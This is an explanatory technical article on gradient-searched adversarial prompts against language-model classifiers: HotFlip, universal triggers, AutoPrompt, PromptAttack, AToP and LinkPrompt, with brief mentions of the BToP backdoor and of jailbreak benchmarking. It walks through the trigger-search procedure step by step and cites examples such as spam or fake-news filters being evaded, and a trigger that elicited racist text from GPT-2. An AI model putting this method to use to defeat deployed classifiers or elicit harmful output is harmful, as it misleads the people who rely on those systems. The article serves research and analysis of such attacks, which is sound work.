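# Prompt-level attacks on language models: gradient-searched prompts, universal triggers and LinkPrompt

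## Prompt-based classifiers and what an attacker can change

A language model computes how probable each word is at a given position in a text. The result depends on the text and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A prompt-level attack changes the text but not the weights. This is often the only practical way to get an advertisement past a spam filter or an invented story past a fake-news detector, because the attacker writes part of the model's input but cannot change the model itself.

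*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of this attack that does not have to be redone for each text. Its universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pushes a model towards a wrong answer on almost any input an attacker adds it to. The later attacks PromptAttack (2022), AToP (2022) and LinkPrompt (2024) targeted a newer kind of classifier, which sorts texts by filling in a blank. LinkPrompt's name refers to linking the words of a trigger together.

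### One film review, two classifiers

Most of these experiments use RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights. Its developers trained it by masked-word prediction, in which they hid words in ordinary text and adjusted the weights so that the model gave the hidden words a higher probability. A model that has had general training like this but has not yet been trained for a specific task is called a pre-trained model.

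A prompt-based classifier puts its input into a template, a fixed text with a blank in it. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gives the example of the review "No reason to watch it.", which becomes "No reason to watch it. It was [mask]." The model then scores words for the blank, as it did in training. A small table called the verbalizer links "great" to the label positive and "terrible" to the label negative, and the classifier picks the label whose word scores higher.

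The arithmetic is short. The model turns the whole line into vectors, one for each token. Call the vector at the blank $h$. Every word $v$ in the vocabulary already has a vector $w_v$ from pre-training, and the word's score is the product $w_v \cdot h$. If $M(y)$ is the word that the verbalizer assigns to label $y$, the probability of that label for review $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_{M(y)} \cdot h)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{M(y')} \cdot h)}$$

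where the sum runs over the labels. Suppose "great" scores 1 and "terrible" scores 3. The exponentials are 2.7 and 20.1, so the label negative gets 20.1/22.8, or 88%. An attacker who wants this review to pass as praise does not have to make "great" a plausible word for the blank. Some unrelated word may well top the vocabulary. Only the gap between the two label words counts, and any change to the text that moves $h$ far enough to reverse that gap flips the label.

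A conventional classifier starts from the same pre-trained model but has no template. It takes the vector at a marker in front of the text and multiplies it by a new layer of weights, with one row for each label. For two labels on RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new weights, which start as random numbers and must be learned from labelled reviews alone. Builders usually fine-tune a prompt-based classifier too, which shifts the model's existing weights a little, but this adds no new layer, and the model can do much of the task before fine-tuning.

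A prompt-based classifier can do well with few or no labelled examples. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, Gao and colleagues got 83.6% accuracy with the template and no labelled reviews. With 16 labelled reviews per class, a prompt-based classifier reached 92.7% and a conventional one 81.4%. Conventional fine-tuning on the whole training set gave 95.0%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the gap at 16 examples per class was wider, with 77.2% for prompting and 48.4% for conventional fine-tuning, and it closed only at around 256 examples per class. Prompting did much worse than conventional fine-tuning on one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Gao and colleagues point out that ungrammatical sentences are unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary text.

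In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained both kinds of classifier on growing amounts of data and measured how many more labelled examples the conventional one needed to reach the same accuracy. It needed about 3,500 more on MNLI, a large inference dataset, about 750 more on a set of yes-or-no questions and about 280 more on a small inference task. On WiC, where the classifier must tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it needed 424 fewer, so the prompt did harm there. For most tasks, though, a team with a few dozen labelled examples had good reason to prefer a template.

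It is less clear whether the wording of the template matters, and PromptAttack depends on it. When Gao and colleagues moved the blank to the end or swapped the two sentences, accuracy on SNLI fell by more than ten points. Le Scao and Rush compared several sensible human-written templates and found that the differences between them were mostly no larger than the variation between training runs. Any template that makes sense will probably work, but one that breaks up the sentence probably won't. Even with "great" and "terrible" swapped in the verbalizer, fine-tuning on 32 reviews still brought accuracy to 83.2%.

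### What the attacker can alter

The obvious attack is to change the review itself, swapping words for near-synonyms until the label flips. This works, but the attacker has to start again with each text, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, note that such methods often need hundreds of classifier queries per example.

Whoever builds the classifier controls its template. In *PromptAttack*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) search for template words that make the wrong label likely. An ordinary user cannot change the template, so this attack matters mainly where a builder uses a template from somebody else.

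A trigger is a short sequence of tokens that the attacker adds at the edge of every review, next to the template, without changing the template or the review's own words. AToP, by Xu and colleagues, and LinkPrompt, by Xu and Wang (2024; a different Xu), both work this way. Xu and Wang also tried to make the trigger's words fit together.

Finally, an attacker can change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues also built BToP, a backdoor attack that trains a pre-trained model to give a hidden response to certain rare tokens. The attack assumes that someone will later download the model and build a classifier on it. BToP is not a prompt-level attack, but it is useful to compare the others with it.

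A malicious template and a trigger can look exactly alike in the model's input. In PromptAttack, the model receives the review, five odd tokens and a blank, and the input in AToP looks the same if the builder used a bare blank as the template. But PromptAttack's tokens are the template itself, and Shi and colleagues chose them by their effect on labelled data from the task under attack. In AToP, the attacker adds the tokens to the input of a classifier that its builder fine-tuned without them, having found them without seeing that classifier or its data.

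| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (2019) | The task model with its gradients; labelled examples of the task | Adds a trigger to the input |
| PromptAttack | All the model's weights; labelled task data; control of the template | The template |
| AToP | The public pre-trained model with its gradients; plain text | Adds a trigger to the input |
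| LinkPrompt | The public pre-trained model with its gradients; plain text | Adds a trigger to the input |
| BToP | The pre-trained model before its release; plain text | The weights, and later adds a trigger to the input |

(A gradient tells the attacker how a small change in the input would change the model's error.)

Some of these entries need a qualification. Wallace and colleagues needed the task model only while searching for a trigger, which anyone could then use. They point out that an attacker could also search on their own model, trained on similar data, and hope that the trigger also works on the victim's model. The AToP attacker, by contrast, knows slightly more than "plain text" suggests. Xu and colleagues hid words near the beginning or end of their practice texts, because that is where templates usually put the blank. For one variant, they also chose which triggers to try based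 on whether the victim's template puts the blank before or after the text, a small detail about the victim that is easy to guess.

### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly when nobody attacks it. The attack success rate is the share of those correctly labeled examples that the classifier mislabels once the attacker adds the trigger.

Suppose a classifier labels 86 of 100 reviews correctly, and a trigger flips 43 of those 86. The attack success rate is 43/86, or 50%. Accuracy under attack falls to 43% if the trigger corrects none of the 14 reviews that were already wrong, but it may well correct some. Suppose half the reviews are positive, the classifier's errors are split evenly between the two classes, and the trigger makes it answer "negative" every time. The trigger then turns all 43 correct positives into errors and corrects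 the 7 negative reviews that the classifier had labelled positive. The success rate is again 50%, but accuracy is now 50%. On a two-class task, a success rate of 50% can therefore mean that the trigger makes the classifier give every example the same label. Separate figures for positive and negative examples, such as Wallace and colleagues give, would show this.

Shi and colleagues use "attack success rate" differently, to mean the number of percentage points by which accuracy drops. By their definition, the fall from 86% to 43% would be a success rate of 43%.

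An attack on a classifier can be checked against the true label, so there is no argument about whether it worked. With chat models, the result depends on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. One method, translation into rarely used languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted every reply without a stock phrase of refusal as a success, but in only 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. Success rates on classifiers and on chat models therefore measure different things, even when the trigger is the same.

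The number of attempts is a problem for both. Xu and colleagues give their attacker several triggers to try on each example, three in the case of AToP, and count an attack as successful if any one of them changes the prediction. Suppose each of three triggers, on its own, flips 20% of the correctly classified examples. If all three flip the same examples, the combined rate is 20%. If they never overlap, it is 60%, and if they succeed independently, it is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. In general, the rate for independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and $K$ is the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Triggers from the same search are unlikely to be independent, because any of them will probably flip a review that the classifier only just gets right, so the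 true inflation should be lower than the formula gives.

The rule is reasonable for an attacker who can submit three versions of a text and see which one gets through, but not for one who has a single chance to post. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to comparisons that mix such cases, and liken them to a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Xu and Wang define their success rate for a single trigger, so their figure for LinkPrompt is not directly comparable with the figure for AToP in Xu and colleagues' paper. Xu and Wang's rerun of AToP in their own setting gives a safer comparison.

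An attacker with three tries will flip some predictions by luck, so searched triggers need to be compared with random words. Xu and colleagues drew sets of three random word strings and scored them by the same any-of-three rule. Random strings of five words flipped 33.0% of the correct predictions on SST, a set of film-review sentences, with a wide spread between templates, and 5.6% on news topics. A searched trigger set that scored 50% on both would therefore be 17 points better than random words on the film reviews and 44 points better on the news. Text length may explain part of the difference between datasets, since five added words make up a larger share of a short text. Random strings flipped 29.2% of correct predictions on tweets but only 8.1% on full-length film reviews from IMDB. News items are also short, however, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

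The right baseline also depends on the classifier. When Xu and colleagues ran the same control on conventional classifiers, random five-word strings flipped only 10.8% of correct SST predictions, so part of the prompt-based classifiers' apparent weakness to optimized triggers is a weakness to any irrelevant text. Xu and Wang also include a random-token baseline. Shi and colleagues instead compare their malicious templates with templates from AutoPrompt, a method that searches for words that raise accuracy. The drop they report is therefore measured from a template tuned for accuracy, and how far accuracy would have fallen with five random words is unknown.

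## How gradient search finds a universal trigger

Random words flip some predictions by luck, but an attacker who wants a reliable trigger has to search for one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, which is too many to try. PromptAttack, AToP and LinkPrompt each use the model's gradient to decide which tokens to try. The method is older than all three attacks. Researchers first used it to change single letters in news stories.

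### Why a token cannot be nudged

An attacker who wants a particular label searches for a trigger that lowers the loss for that label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the label. In the film-review example above, the label positive had a probability of about 12%, so its loss was −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. The prediction flips at a probability of 50%, where the loss would be about 0.7.

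Lowering the loss is straightforward on an image classifier. An image is a grid of brightness values, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses these rates to make some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, and the result is still an image.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly, as they could by brightening a pixel in an image. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a row of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding and take a small step along it, but the new vector will almost certainly match no row in the table, and therefore no token. Wallace and colleagues tried taking this step and then moving to the nearest real embedding, but their search converged faster with a method that considers only real tokens.

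Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced that method. They treat the whole swap, from one token to another, as a single step, and use the gradient to estimate its effect. Call the current token's embedding $e_a$, the candidate's embedding $e_b$, and the gradient of the loss at the current token $g$. Close to $e_a$ the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, so

$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

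The right-hand side multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the matching coordinate of the gradient and adds up the results.

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same thing in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them zero except for a 1 at the token in question. Swapping $a$ for $b$ puts −1 at the old token and +1 at the new one, which gives an estimated change of

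$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

where $x_v$ is the entry for token $v$. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row, so $\partial L / \partial x_v$ equals $e_v \cdot g$ and the two formulas agree.

Estimating the effect of every possible swap at every position takes one forward pass through the model, which gives the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each swap, or about 5 million passes for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

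Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. In a story about Soweto, they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P. The classifier's prediction changed from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

### Four candidate words by hand

A small invented example shows how the estimate works and how it fails. Suppose the trigger's current word is "the", with the two-dimensional embedding (1, 1), and that the loss for the attacker's target label depends on the embedding $(x, y)$ in that position as follows:

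$$L(x, y) = (x-3)^2 + (y-2)^2$$

A short formula for the loss lets us check every step by hand. A real model has no such formula, because its loss depends on the whole network.

At "the", the loss is 4 + 1 = 5. The gradient is $(2(x-3),\ 2(y-2))$, which at this point is (−4, −2), so increasing either coordinate should lower the loss. The embedding of "film" is (2, 1), which differs from that of "the" by (1, 0), so the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−4) + 0 × (−2) = −4. A forward pass with "film" gives a true loss of 1 + 1 = 2, a change of −3, which is close to the estimate.

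| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | −4 | 2 | −3 |
| zoning | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | −6 | 1 | −4 |
| quartz | (5, 2) | (4, 1) | −18 | 4 | −1 |
| dull | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | +4 | 10 | +5 |

The estimate ranks "quartz" far ahead of the other candidates, but its true loss is 4, barely below the starting loss. The estimated change of −18 would bring the loss down to −13, which is impossible because this loss is never negative. The slope at "the" points towards "quartz", but along that path the loss levels out and rises again long before reaching "quartz". With this formula, the error in the estimate equals the square of the distance between the embeddings of "the" and the candidate, which is 1 for "film" and 17 for "quartz".

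The remedy is to use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run a forward pass with each candidate on it to get the actual loss. For the top two candidates, "quartz" and "zoning", the losses are 4 and 1, so the attacker chooses "zoning".

An attacker who trusted the estimate alone would move to "quartz", where the gradient is (4, 0). From there, "dull" has the best estimate, with a predicted change of −20 and a true loss of 10. From "dull", "quartz" has the best estimate again, so the search would alternate between these two words and never try "zoning".

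Forward passes can only correct the order within the shortlist, though, so a good word that the estimate ranks too low never gets tested. Wallace and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist for a five-word trigger on a sentiment classifier and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the attack.

Later work has tried to improve the ranking. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen kind of output. They suspected that a single gradient at the current token is a poor guide to distant tokens, so they averaged gradients taken at several random tokens, which worked better in their experiments. This would not fix the ranking in the example above, where an average over all five words still puts "quartz" first.

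*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) deals with distance more directly in its search for tokens that a language model cannot repeat correctly. At each step, it ranks only the 32 tokens closest to the current one, then measures the best eight exactly. In the example, leaving out just the most distant word puts "zoning" on top. But each step is short, so the search may take many steps to reach a good token far away.

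The basic estimate is still used, for example in greedy coordinate gradient search, a later method for attacking chat models, but recent searches don't always rely on it alone. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) looked for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They took about half of their swaps from the gradient's top 512 tokens and sampled the other half from words to which the model gave high probability at that position.

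### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip finds changes to one particular text. Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate to find a trigger for every text in a dataset, and wrote their goal as

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $t$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $f(t_{adv}; t)$ is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss.

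The gradient is also an average over reviews. Suppose that at the trigger's first position it is (−4, −2) for one review and (−2, 2) for another. The average is (−3, 0). The second coordinates cancel, so the search prefers tokens with a large first coordinate, which lower the loss on both reviews. Over a whole batch, features specific to single reviews tend to cancel in the same way.

The search minimizes the average loss across texts, and a trigger can achieve a low average while failing on a fair number of them. The loss also falls when the trigger makes an already wrong prediction more confident, which does not raise the attack success rate.

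The full search runs as follows:

1. The attacker decides on a length and fills the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. The attacker puts the trigger in front of every text in a batch, runs the model forwards and backwards, and averages the gradient at each trigger position.
3. For each position, the attacker computes the estimate for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best $k$.
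4. Working from left to right, the attacker puts these candidates into the trigger, measures the true loss on the batch with a forward pass, and keeps the best version or versions.
5. The attacker takes a new batch and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the trigger stops improving.

Step 3 covers the whole vocabulary but takes less compute than a forward pass, because it only computes dot products. Wallace and colleagues kept 20 candidates per position for sentiment and reading comprehension, 40 for inference and 100 for text generation. Searches from different starting words ended with similar losses, so a model seems to have many effective triggers rather than just one.

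Step 4 can use a greedy search, which keeps only the best version of the trigger after each position, or a beam search, which keeps several. For example, a beam search that keeps five versions tries every candidate for the next position on each of them, then keeps the best five results. With 20 candidates, this takes up to 100 forward passes per position, compared with 20 for a greedy search.

The extra passes help when a word is useful only in combination with another. Suppose "why" in the first position lowers the loss from 5 to 4, while "known" lowers it only to 4.5. Adding "because" in the second position gives a loss of 3.8 for "why because" and 2 for "known because". A greedy search keeps only "why" after the first position and ends at 3.8. A beam of two keeps both words and finds the better pair.

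Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made little or no difference to attacks on classifiers but greatly improved attacks on reading comprehension. A plausible reason is that a reading-comprehension trigger depends more on how its words combine. The attacker plants a false answer in the trigger, and the other words have to make that answer look right. When they shuffled the words around the planted answer, the average success rate on "why" questions fell from 31.6% to 1.7%. On "where" questions it fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%, so word order matters much more for some triggers than for others.

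Beam search can also help attacks on classifiers. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of ten to make their news classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. Their greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence. But they combined many letter changes in one story, while the sentiment and inference triggers are only one to three words long.

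In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead start by searching for a separate trigger for each context. They then combine these into one trigger, position by position. At each position, they choose from tokens whose embeddings are close to the average embedding of the separate triggers' tokens, and they keep a change only if it raises the average score over all contexts.

### What the triggers did

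Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that used a recurrent network, an older kind of model that reads a sentence one word at a time. They searched for triggers on the development set and tested them on the separate test set. To turn positive predictions negative, they found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, so the trigger flipped at least 66% of the correct predictions.

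In the other direction, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The low rates that Xu and colleagues measured on conventional classifiers suggest that random words could explain only a small part of such drops.

Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. A single word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. Triggers did not have to be real words. Wallace and colleagues also searched over single characters to attack another sentiment model, which builds its word vectors from characters. They found that the string "u^{b" lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

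The inference attack used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. Wallace and colleagues searched for a single word to add to the front of the hypothesis, using the averaged gradients of two models. Adding "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to 0.03% on one model and 0.15% on the other. The second model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Adding "championship" was nearly as effective, but 98.40% of the pairs were labelled neutral instead.

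Predictions on contradiction pairs were much harder to change. The five best trigger words lowered accuracy on these pairs by an average of 8 points for one model and 18 for the other.

For reading comprehension, the model gets a paragraph and a question and has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer it. The attacker chooses a false answer, searches for words to go around it, and puts the whole sequence in front of the paragraph. The loss is the sum of one term for the answer's start position and one for its end position. Wallace and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model marked exactly the planted answer. They also measured how often the planted answer succeeded without the words around it.

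| Question type | Planted answer | Answer alone | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | a violent phrase | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The third column is the fair baseline, and the searched words add between 15 and 35 points to it. They add least for "when" questions, where almost any date in the paragraph seems to have a decent chance. They account for nearly all of the success on "why" questions, although the test set had only 155 of these. The searched words also worked with other answers. When "los angeles" replaced "new york", the success rate on "where" questions was 49.2%. The paper's abstract gives 72% for "why" questions, but the only matching result is for a shortened trigger that Wallace and colleagues tried on a different model.

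The last experiment was on GPT-2, a model that continues a text instead of classifying it. With no label to aim for, Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made these statements more probable as continuations. The search produced a nonsensical sequence of six tokens. The researchers generated 100 texts from it with the smallest GPT-2 model and judged 63 to be explicitly racist. One of the trigger's words names an ethnic group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2 of 100 texts.

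The figure of 63 may be too high. Wallace and colleagues gave each text one of four labels, but the shares they report add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the whole error is in this one, the true figure is 53. They also generated the 100 texts from the trigger alone, with no user's text after it. The count therefore shows that the trigger reliably produces racist text on its own, but they offer only examples to support the claim that it does so whatever a user writes.

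### Is "amazing" an attack?

Adding "amazing" to a bad review might well push a classifier towards "positive" faster than adding the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky". Wallace and colleagues called triggers like "amazing" degenerate, and used a published list of sentiment words to exclude such words from their search.

Adding "amazing" to the start of a review may change which label is correct, because the word is evidence about the writer's opinion. How much it should count depends on the rest of the text. Most readers would still call "amazing a dull and lifeless film" negative, or at least suspect sarcasm, so a classifier that answers "positive" has made a mistake. But if the rest of the review is "some good scenes, though it drags", the praise may now outweigh the complaint, and "positive" is a reasonable answer. The attack success rate would count both cases as successful attacks, because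 it compares every prediction with the review's original label.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced words instead of adding them. If "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", the label should change, so they allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's prediction for only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger avoids most of this restriction because it leaves the review's own words unchanged, but it must still be irrelevant to the classification task.

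By that standard, the sentiment result is fairly clean. No reader would think less of a film because its review begins with "zoning tapping fiennes". The word "comedy" is a little more doubtful because it describes the film, but it isn't praise. The planted answers in reading comprehension are also clean, since nothing in the paragraph supports them.

The inference result is the most dramatic and the hardest to defend. The triggers for entailment pairs include the negative words "nobody" and "never". Someone who reads "nobody a man is outdoors" might take it as a clumsy way of saying that no man is outdoors, and then "contradiction" is the right answer. Even "sad" can break an entailment by adding information to the hypothesis. If the premise describes a man walking and the hypothesis now seems to call him sad, "neutral" is correct. Some of the drop in accuracy to near zero may therefore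 reflect correct answers to altered questions, but it is hard to say how much without asking people to label the altered pairs.

Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers original news stories and versions with changed letters that had fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered stories. The changes had hardly affected what the stories meant to human readers, so the classifier's new answers were errors.

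This distinction matters to anyone who uses the attack success rate to measure how often a model is wrong. A spammer has no reason to care about it if "amazing" gets an advertisement past the filter.

### The same search can improve a prompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used almost the same procedure to make a model more accurate. They wanted to measure how much a pre-trained model has already learned about a task, and they suspected that templates written by people gave too low an estimate. They put several trigger tokens between the input and the blank and searched for tokens that raised the probability of the correct label.

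Each step ranks the whole vocabulary by

$$w \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{prompt})$$

where $w$ is a candidate's embedding and $y$ is the correct label. This is HotFlip's estimate without the current token's embedding, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the ranking. Forward passes then test the top $k$ candidates, with $k$ set to 10 or 100 for sentiment, and the best one goes into the prompt. Shin and colleagues used one batch of data to make the shortlist and another to test it, which makes it harder for a token to win because of the quirks of a single batch.

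The best template the search found for RoBERTa-large put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the SST-2 test set without any change to the model's weights, while the handwritten template, "this movie was [mask]", reached 85.2%. The gap was larger for BERT, an older and smaller model, where the searched template reached 82.3% and the handwritten one 63.2%.

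The template accounts for only part of this gain. Shin and colleagues also searched for the label words, and in their example the verbalizer includes "marvelous" and even "philanthrop" as signs of a positive review. The search used labelled training data as well, while the handwritten template needed none.

The same procedure can find a helpful prompt, but the tokens must have a different effect. "Zoning tapping fiennes" can succeed by pushing the prediction for every review towards "negative". A helpful prompt has to make the word in the blank depend more on the review, so the same five words must raise the score for "positive" on good reviews and the score for "negative" on bad ones. Nonsense words can evidently do this too, so odd wording alone does not show that a template is malicious.

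### Universal over what?

A trigger can be universal across inputs, labels, tasks or models, but a trigger that is universal in one of these senses may not be in the others.

HotFlip is not universal in any of these senses, because it starts a new search for every text. Wallace and colleagues claim that their triggers are universal over inputs, but only inputs of a particular kind, such as any positive film review or any paragraph paired with a "who" question.

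The claim of universality does not extend to labels, and the sentiment attack needed a separate search for each direction. This is hard to avoid with only two labels. A trigger that adds a fixed amount to the score for "negative" will flip positive reviews but make the classifier more confident that negative reviews are negative. To cause errors in both classes, the trigger would have to reverse the classifier's judgement, which a push in one direction cannot do. With three labels, one trigger can cause errors in two classes. The word "nobody" worked on both entailment and neutral pairs because it sent both to "contradiction".

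Wallace and colleagues left it to future research to find triggers that work on several tasks. They report that their triggers also work on other models, but they tested this separately, and nothing in the search objective ensures it.

AutoPrompt's tokens are universal in two senses: they are the same for all inputs, and they have to help with every label. But Shin and colleagues search for a new prompt for each task and model, and claim no broader universality. PromptAttack is also tied to a single task. The triggers of AToP and LinkPrompt, by contrast, have to work on classifiers built after the search, for any task.

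## Malicious templates found by gradient search

AutoPrompt searches for a few odd tokens that make a prompt-based classifier more accurate. PromptAttack (Shi et al.) runs nearly the same search to find tokens that make the classifier less accurate. It puts these tokens in the template itself, so the classifier reads them with every input.

A later attack, also called PromptAttack, changes the input rather than the template and needs no gradients. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) ask a chat model to rewrite a sentence so that its meaning stays the same but the model itself misclassifies the new version. In one example, adding ":)" was enough to mislead GPT-3.5.

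### Building the template

The first step is to choose the label words, and Shi and colleagues copied it from AutoPrompt. They train a small classifier to predict the label from $h$, the vector at the blank:

$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y + \beta_y)$$

Here $u_y$ and $\beta_y$ are learned weights for label $y$. The classifier is then applied to each vocabulary word, with the word's vector $w_v$ in place of $h$. A word's score at the blank is $w_v \cdot h$, so a word whose vector resembles the $h$ produced by a positive review will tend to score high after positive reviews. The three words that the classifier rates highest for each label go into the verbalizer, and the label's probability is the sum of their probabilities. For RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the negative words were "worst", "Worse" and "blames", and the positive ones were "shine", "Lens" and the fragment "illance". These odd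 words are not part of the attack, since the AutoPrompt baseline chooses its label words in the same way.

The template consists of the review, five slots and the blank, and each slot starts as a mask token. The attacker scores each candidate token as AutoPrompt does, by taking the dot product of its embedding and the gradient for the true label. AutoPrompt keeps the tokens with the highest scores, whereas PromptAttack keeps the 100 with the lowest. For example, if the gradient at a slot is (2, −1), AutoPrompt would favor a token with the embedding (1, 0), which scores 2, over one with (−2, 1), which scores −5, and PromptAttack would do the opposite.

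Shi and colleagues tried three ways of assembling five tokens from these candidates:

- Random replacement picks a slot at random, tries all 100 candidates there, keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the training data, and repeats. Some slots may never come up and so keep their mask token, which happened mostly when training data was scarce.
- Beam search fills the slots from left to right, so it leaves none empty. With a beam of two, as in the paper's illustration, it would test 100 tokens in the first slot and 200 combinations in each of the other four, or 900 templates in all.
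- The third method uses GPT-2 to make the template more readable. The attacker trains GPT-2 on the task's texts, gives it each candidate as a first word, lets it write the rest, and keeps the result with the lowest training accuracy.

### Accuracy under attack

Shi and colleagues used three review datasets: SST-2, IMDB and the short summaries that Amazon customers write above their video-game reviews. They took 24,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples from each, and reported equal numbers of positive and negative texts. For the few-shot runs, they cut the training data to 100 examples per class.

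| Dataset | Model | Training examples | AutoPrompt | Random replacement | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 24,000 | 82.30% | 44.61% | 49.08% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-base | 24,000 | 85.44% | 46.90% | 44.03% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 24,000 | 89.79% | 42.43% | 33.02% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa-large | 24,000 | 84.45% | 43.23% | 49.69% |
| Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 24,000 | 87.23% | 42.00% | 46.90% |
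| SST-2 | RoBERTa-base | 200 | 80.16% | 49.08% | 40.48% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 200 | 73.97% | 46.69% | 46.22% |
| Amazon | RoBERTa-base | 200 | 74.70% | 47.01% | 48.05% |
| Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 200 | 70.69% | 43.47% | 45.70% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa-base | 200 | 66.46% | 49.27% | 44.79% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa-large | 200 | 69.98% | 46.67% | 48.85% |

The largest drop, almost 57 points, came from beam search on RoBERTa-large with SST-2. But beam search did better than random replacement in only five of the eleven rows, even though it is the more thorough method.

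The drops are smaller in the few-shot runs, mainly because the baselines are lower. Accuracy under attack is about the same as with the full training data. On the Amazon reviews, few-shot RoBERTa-large has lower accuracy under attack than RoBERTa-base with both methods, and its drop is smaller only because its baseline is four points lower. Shi and colleagues measure success by the size of the drop, so they conclude that RoBERTa-base is more vulnerable when data is scarce, and suggest that the larger model overfits short texts.

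### Why most results stop near 50%

With two equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random or gives every review the same label is right half the time. All but one of the 23 accuracies under attack (22 in the table, plus one for the GPT-2 method) lie between 40% and 50%. Most of the templates therefore made the classifier useless but not reliably wrong. The clear exception is the 33.02%, where reversing the classifier's answers would give 67% accuracy.

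The search objective probably explains much of this. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90% on every review, and a new token pushes all predictions towards "negative". At first, the changes in the right label's log-probability on positive and negative reviews cancel out. But a push that lowers the right label's probability to 50% on positive reviews raises it to almost 99% on negative ones. A further small push then lowers the log-probability by 0.5 per unit on positive reviews and raises it by only about 0.01 on negative ones. The average therefore keeps falling, so the gradient still points towards more of the same push, even though accuracy is already at 50% and can't go lower this way. The assembly step does compare accuracies, but only for templates built from candidates selected using the gradient.

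To push accuracy well below 50%, a template has to make the model rate good reviews lower than bad ones. The template that reached 33.02% contains the word "whereas". This may make the model more likely to predict a word that contrasts with the review, though that is a guess from a single template.

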